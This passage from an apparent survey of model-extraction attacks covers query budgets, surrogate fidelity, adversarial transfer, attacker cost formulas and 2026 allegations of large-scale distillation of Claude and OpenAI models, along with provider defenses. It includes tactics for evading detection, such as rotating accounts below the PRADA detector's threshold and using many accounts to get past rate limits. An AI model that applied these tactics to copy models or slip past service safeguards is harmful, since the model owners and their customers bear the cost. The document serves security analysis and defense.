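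A surrogate can fail even when its goal is narrow, as Chen and colleagues' first surrogate for four commands did. When budgets for partial copies appear beside budgets for whole models, there should also be a note of what each budget covers.

### The goal measured

How much an attacker gains from a query budget depends on whether they want a working copy of the target or adversarial examples that transfer to it. In Moshruba and Parsa's tests, with the same budget of 102,400 queries, the clothing surrogate agreed with its target much less often than the digit surrogate did, but its adversarial examples transferred far more often.

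Measured agreement also depends on the test inputs. All three surrogates agreed with their targets on 60% to 66% of random noise inputs. The CIFAR-10 surrogate matched its target very poorly on real photographs, but a test using only noise would rank it slightly above the digit surrogate.

Surrogates with the same fidelity can also differ in other ways, such as how fairly they treat different groups of people. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* found this with tabular data, medical images and text. The researchers point out that a limited set of the target's answers never determines a single surrogate, because many different models fit those answers almost equally well.

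Transferability also depends on how the attacker makes the adversarial examples on the local models, which requires no queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, only 0% to 16% of adversarial examples transferred. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the method they used, DeepFool, makes changes too small to carry over to another model. Suya and colleagues found that running one attack for longer on the local models raised its success rate for a chosen wrong class from under 20% to nearly 80%. The attack had succeeded on the local models almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the gain. If two papers report different transfer rates for the same number of queries, the difference may come entirely from how the researchers made the adversarial examples.

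### Comparing 800 queries with 20 million

Papernot and colleagues fooled hosted digit classifiers after 800 queries, while Truong and colleagues used 20 million on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The second budget is 25,000 times the first, but the attacks had different targets, so the ratio alone doesn't measure their relative efficiency. The next table shows cases between these two. Its first two rows come from Moshruba and Parsa's tests of the Papernot attack, and the next two from *Attackers Can Do Better*.

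| Task | Real images the attacker held | Surrogate's starting weights | Labels | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100, then altered | Random | Hard | 800 | 89.8% agreement |
| CIFAR-10 | 100, then altered | Random | Hard | 102,400 | 24.4% agreement |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | ImageNet | Hard | 5,000 | 88.5% agreement |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | Random | Hard | 45,000 | 91.4% agreement |
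| CIFAR-10 | None | Random | Soft | 20 million | 88.1% accuracy |

The attack that seemed efficient on digits used 128 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 (second row) and still produced a very poor copy.

The other rows divide the difference into three steps. Going from no photographs to 45,000 real ones cuts the number of queries by a factor of 444, even though the attacker also loses the probabilities. Pretrained weights then cut it by a factor of 9. The remaining step, from 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 to 800 on digits, is a factor of 6.25. Multiplied together,

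$$444 \times 9 \times 6.25 \approx 25{,}000.$$

By this calculation, most of the difference comes from the photographs that Truong and colleagues' attacker did not have. The factors are rough because the scores are not identical and the researchers tested only certain budgets. The last factor also understates how much harder CIFAR-10 is, because the digit surrogate had no pretraining. For the two surrogates that started from random weights, the number of queries rises from 800 for digits to 45,000 for CIFAR-10, a factor of 56.

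## What the budgets cost an attacker

Most of these attacks are cheap at list prices. If a service charges $1 per 1,000 queries, the 800 queries that were enough to fool a hosted digit classifier cost $0.80, and the 20 million in a data-free attack cost $20,000. The attacker has other expenses too:

$$C = p\,(Q_{\text{build}} + N q) + C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{training}} + C_{\text{failed}} + C_{\text{access}}$$

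Here $p$ is the price of a query, $Q_{\text{build}}$ is the number of queries used to build the surrogate, $N$ is the number of adversarial examples the attacker wants, and $q$ is the number of queries used for each one. The remaining terms cover collecting inputs, training the surrogate, failed attempts, and getting around the service's limits.

### Queries times price

The costs in the table cover only the queries used to build the surrogate. Where a study gave no price, the cost is based on $1 per 1,000 queries, the low end of the range that Orekondy and colleagues reported for commercial image services in 2019.

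| Attack | Construction queries | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, smallest budget | 800 | $1 per 1,000 | $0.80 |
| Papernot and colleagues, MetaMind | 6,400 to 9,600 | $1 per 1,000 | $6.40 to $9.60 |
| Yu and colleagues, four commercial targets | 1,500 to 2,550 | Study's own figures | $1.00 to $7.65 |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, generated pictures | 10,000 | $1 per 1,000 | $10 |
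| Orekondy and colleagues | 60,000 | $1 per 1,000 | $60 |
| Truong and colleagues, house numbers | 2 million | $1 per 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Truong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | $1 per 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | $1 per 1,000 | $30,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, speech | 1,500 (625 minutes) | $0.024 per minute | $15 |
| Krishna and colleagues, four text tasks | 9,427 to 392,702 | Study's own figures | $5 to $388 |
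| Wallace and colleagues, Google translation | 4.5 million | Study's own figures | $12,803 |
| Birch and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 100,000 | Study's own figures | $50 |

Prices per query vary much less than query counts. Birch and colleagues paid $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and the translation queries would have cost about $2.85 per 1,000. The speech queries were the most expensive, at $10 per 1,000, because each was 25 seconds long. The highest rate is 20 times the lowest, while the largest query budget in the table is 37,500 times the smallest.

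These rates come from studies published between 2019 and 2023. To update the estimates, a reader can multiply the query counts by a service's current price. At $3 per 1,000 queries, for example, the CIFAR-10 attack by Truong and colleagues would cost $60,000, and the smallest attack on a digit classifier would cost $2.40.

Attacks on language models need a separate cost calculation because output tokens usually cost more than prompt tokens. Suppose a service charges $2 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and counts hidden reasoning as output. The table applies these invented prices to the two invented attacks from the section on large language models.

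| | Short answers | Long explanations with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Prompt tokens | 20 million | 0.5 million |
| Output tokens | 2 million | 45 million |
| Cost of prompts | $40 | $1 |
| Cost of output | $20 | $450 |
| Total | $60 | $451 |
| Cost per query | $0.0006 | $0.045 |

The attack with a tenth of the queries costs more than seven times as much, so Model Leeching's price of $50 for 100,000 short answers is a poor guide to the cost of copying a current model's long explanations.

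### Data, training and failed attempts

Inputs were free for many of these attacks, which used public photographs, Wikipedia text or generated images. Inputs that few people have, such as medical scans, are expensive.

Training the surrogate can also be cheap. One of the diffusion-model attacks trains its CIFAR-10 surrogate in ten minutes on one graphics card, which would cost about $0.33 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Data-free attacks with millions of queries need far more computation because they train both a generator and a surrogate over thousands of rounds.

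Published budgets usually leave out tuning and failed attempts. Truong and colleagues got poor results when they tried to reproduce MAZE. An attacker who spent $30,000 on 30 million queries and got similarly poor results might have to start again. If one full attempt in three succeeds, a working surrogate costs, on average, three times as much as one attempt.

Large budgets also take time. Google's Perspective service allows one request per second. At that rate, 800 queries take 13 minutes, 60,000 take about 17 hours and 20 million take 231 days. An attacker could finish sooner by using many accounts, which adds to the cost of access.

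### Break-even with direct query attacks

A direct query attack needs no surrogate but uses more queries on each adversarial example. Building a surrogate saves queries when

$$Q_{\text{build}} < N\,(q_{\text{direct}} - q_{\text{surrogate}}),$$

where $q_{\text{direct}}$ and $q_{\text{surrogate}}$ are the average numbers of queries per successful example. Dividing $Q_{\text{build}}$ by the saving per example gives the break-even number of examples. If the surrogate saves nothing on each example, it never pays for itself.

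For speech, Chen and colleagues used about 1,500 queries to build their surrogate, and Guo and colleagues assume that each example then takes another 100. The next table compares this attack with the direct attacks by Zheng and colleagues (Occam) and by Guo and colleagues (PhantomSound). The last column gives minutes of audio, which speech services charge for. It is based on 25 seconds for each query used to build the surrogate, six seconds for each later query in that attack, one second for each PhantomSound query and an assumed six seconds for each Occam query.

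| Direct attack | Queries per example | Examples to break even, by queries | Examples to break even, by audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Occam, Google | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| PhantomSound, chosen error, Google | 1,997 | 1 | 27 |
| PhantomSound, chosen error, Amazon | 1,229 | 2 | 60 |
| PhantomSound, any error, Google | 345 | 7 | Never |

In the third row, PhantomSound sends about 33 minutes of audio per example and the surrogate attack sends 10. The surrogate attack saves 23 minutes per example, so it takes 27 examples to offset the 625 minutes used to build the surrogate. In the last row, PhantomSound needs less than six minutes per example, so the surrogate attack uses more audio in total no matter how many examples the attacker makes.

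Billing rules can change this result. If a service rounds every request up to the next 15 seconds, each one-second PhantomSound query is billed as 15 seconds, and the break-even point in the third row falls from 27 examples to two.

The comparison has other limits. PhantomSound's goal is easier than producing a whole command. The surrogate covers only ten phrases, so an attacker who wants an eleventh needs more construction queries. An update to the service can also make the surrogate obsolete before it has saved as many queries as it took to build. Neither method is worth the queries if an attack that uses only public models, such as ZQ-Attack, works.

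At $0.024 per minute, one Occam example would cost about $72, one PhantomSound example that causes a chosen error on Google about $0.80, and the speech surrogate with its first example $15.24. These sums are small, so an attacker might care more about time or the risk of detection than about money.

An attacker who builds a surrogate with millions of queries has to attack many more images before it saves queries overall. Beetham and colleagues used 20 million queries to build a surrogate whose adversarial examples transferred 91% of the time, so each success took about 1.1 further queries. The Square Attack, which queries the target directly, averaged 2,317 queries per image in Suya and colleagues' tests. Compared with that, the surrogate would break even after about 8,600 images. Trying public local models first reduced the Square Attack's average to 117 queries, which would raise the break-even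 point to about 173,000 images. These break-even points are rough because the two studies attacked different targets.

### Whether stealing costs less than labelling

Researchers often assume that copying a model is cheaper than training one from scratch. Shafran and colleagues dispute this for attackers who want an accurate classifier. They argue that theft pays only if

$$n\,(p_l + c_c) > n_a\,(p_a + c_a).$$

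The left side is what the target's owner spent on $n$ training inputs, each of which cost $c_c$ to collect and $p_l$ to label. The right side gives the same costs for the attacker, who pays the service $p_a$ per query. The formula leaves out the cost of training either model.

They apply it to CIFAR-10. Labelling all 60,000 photographs would cost $2,000 through Google's labelling service or $2,400 through Amazon's, which charges $0.04 per image. They treat the photographs as free, since anyone can collect such pictures from the web. An attacker who sends 20 million queries would then save money only if

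$$p_a < \frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012,$$

or $0.12 per 1,000 queries. (The paper attributes the $2,400 to Google, but it is Amazon's price. Google's would give a limit of $0.10.) At $1 per 1,000, the queries cost more than eight times as much as the labels. Shafran and colleagues conclude that this attack stops being worthwhile once the service charges even a minimal price.

An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs and sends only those would break even at $0.80 per query. This comparison makes the attack look better value than it is, because it weighs the cost of labelling the full dataset against the cost of a surrogate trained on 5% of it. A surrogate trained on 10% of the target's images was still much less accurate than the target. One trained on half of the images reached 92.1% accuracy, within 4 percentage points of the target.

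The comparison is based on their finding, described earlier, that an attacker who has suitable data gets little from the target except labels. Surrogates trained on the true labels also learned about as fast as those trained on the target's answers, so the target's probabilities did not shorten training.

Queries from other sources helped mainly when the attacker had very little suitable data. Adding these queries improved the surrogate's performance by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them.

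Even that benefit depends on the target returning its real predictions for unusual inputs. When the researchers modified the targets to return plausible but false answers at low confidence, unrelated queries became much less useful, and some surrogates did no better than ones trained without them. The change had less effect on a text classifier, because sentences from Wikipedia resembled its real inputs. An attack like Knockoff Nets, which relies on unrelated photographs, could therefore become more expensive even if the price per query stayed the same.

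There is good evidence that the target mostly supplies labels, and those labels can be cheap. At $1 per 1,000 queries, each label costs $0.001, a fortieth of Amazon's price for human labelling, so labelling 60,000 photographs would cost an attacker $60 instead of $2,400. ChatGPT's answers were similarly cheap for Birch and colleagues. However, human labels don't repeat the target's mistakes, which matters to an attacker who wants accuracy.

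Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the target may be the cheapest source of labels in some fields, such as medicine. CIFAR-10 is unusually cheap to reproduce. If a company spent a hypothetical $5 on collecting and labelling each of 60,000 scans, its data would cost $300,000. An attack using 20 million queries at $1 per 1,000 would cost $20,000, which is less than the cost of the data if each scan costs more than about $0.33. This comparison assumes that the attack works as well on scans as it does on CIFAR-10.

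The argument also leaves out adversarial examples, because the study measures success only by accuracy. For reconnaissance, the target's answers can be more useful than ordinary labels. With 20 million queries, Beetham and colleagues' best surrogate produced adversarial examples that transferred to the target far more often than those from a model trained on the target's own data.

### How many queries organisations allow

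An attacker who can afford the queries may still be unable to send them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how many queries a third party could send to their systems, and compared the answers with 40 papers on model stealing.

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
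|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Organisations mostly allowed very few queries or set no limit, while 25 of the 40 papers have budgets between 100 and 100,000. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often give the attacker too many queries. The paper's text swaps the figures for "fewer than 100" and "unlimited", but this makes no practical difference.

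The categories are broad, so they give only a range for each attack. The lower figure below counts respondents whose systems would certainly allow the attack's query budget, and the higher figure adds those whose limits might allow it.

| Construction queries | Share of respondents whose systems would allow them |
|---|---|
| 800 | 24.1% to 28.9% |
| 6,400 or 60,000 | 16.7% to 24.1% |
| 20 million | 15.6% to 16.7% |

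An attack that needs 800 queries can therefore reach fewer than twice as many of these systems as one that needs 20 million. Cutting an attack from 20 million queries to 60,000 saves a lot of money but makes few additional systems reachable. Getting below 100 would matter more, because another 15.5% of respondents allow some queries but fewer than 100.

An attacker also has to see the model's outputs. About 35% of respondents said that third parties could both send inputs and see outputs. In 4.1% of cases, the model itself was also available, so an attacker would not need to steal it.

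The survey covers AI systems in general, while most of these studies attacked commercial prediction services. Many companies use their models only internally, which probably accounts for much of the 36.5%. A company that sells predictions has to allow queries, and one that charges for each query has little reason to limit customers to 100 queries.

The sample is also limited. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and professional groups between April and July 2023, and 77% of respondents' companies had headquarters in North America or Europe. Only 201 people answered every question. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report that 48.1% of the models could not be queried, which is hard to reconcile with 36.5%. The published categories also don't specify a time period, although 100 queries a day is a very different limit from 100 in total. The figures are better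 evidence that access varies widely than of how many systems an attacker could copy today.

### Copying campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies have since reported copying on a much larger scale than in the research experiments. They call it distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but in these reports they accuse competitors of distilling their models without permission.

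In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A larger allegation followed in June, in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic called the alleged extraction by Alibaba the largest known attack of this kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The letter alleged over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the dates as April 22 to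 June 5.

By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. That period overlaps with the June letter's, so the two figures should not be added. The table gives the average exchanges per account wherever Anthropic reported both numbers.

| Alleged campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
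|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |

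The campaign in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day over its 45 days, which is no more than a busy customer might send. A per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop that. But at its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 860 exchanges per account in a single day, which should be much easier to notice.

These totals are comparable to the budgets of the data-free image attacks, so a large organisation can make tens of millions of queries. But an exchange isn't the same as a construction query. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The totals also don't show how many exchanges a useful copy requires. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges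 than these campaigns collected.

Anthropic says the companies wanted Claude's capabilities, especially in coding, reasoning and using software tools. It does not accuse them of building surrogates to make adversarial examples. The campaigns are therefore evidence that attackers can obtain answers on this scale, but not that anyone uses those answers for the attacks on classifiers and speech services described earlier.

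The US government has made similar accusations. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). It alleges that they extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models, starting no later than late 2024.

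The advisory's dates can't all be right. It says DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The advisory may have combined several campaigns.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a separate campaign. The operators had tried since early July to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

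All of these are allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and similar records, which outsiders cannot easily check. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns to support export controls on advanced chips.

The accused companies have said little. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to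 hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations, saying that they "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The ministry was responding to threats of sanctions after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, so its statement does not address Anthropic's figures.

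### What access adds to the bill

List prices may be a poor guide to what these campaigns cost. NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Anthropic also describes stolen payment cards and stolen API keys (the credentials customers use to send automated requests), which leave someone else paying for the queries. At an assumed price of one cent per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.5 million, but the operators may have paid much less.

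Other costs rise when a service enforces its limits. If an account costs $a$ to set up and lasts for $m$ queries before the service bans it, then the accounts cost

$$C_{\text{access}} = a \cdot \frac{Q}{m},$$

where $Q$ is the total number of queries. Suppose that an account costs $2 and lasts for 1,150 queries, the average in the June allegation. A budget of 20 million queries would then take about 17,400 accounts and add $35,000, more than the $20,000 for the queries themselves. If the service banned accounts twice as quickly, the cost would double to $70,000. A budget of 800 queries would still need only one account. The $2 is invented, and the average is not a measured limit, because some accounts may have stopped for other reasons.

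A service can stop a small-budget attack only if it reacts very early. The PRADA detector raised an alarm after 120 queries in one attack on a digit classifier, so an attacker who stopped using each account after 119 queries would need 54 accounts to make 6,400 queries. At $2 each, the accounts would cost $108, compared with $6.40 for the queries.

OpenAI tries to raise attackers' costs by banning linked accounts, thousands to tens of thousands of them in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's November announcement. OpenAI says it wants people copying its models to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost.

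Services can also make each answer less useful. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In a test described in the same report, surrogates trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on the summaries and final answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers. Shafran and colleagues tested a similar defense, giving false answers, on image and text classifiers. With either defense, the attacker pays full price for queries that do little to improve the surrogate. However, if a service suspected the wrong customer, it would be selling worse answers to an innocent one.
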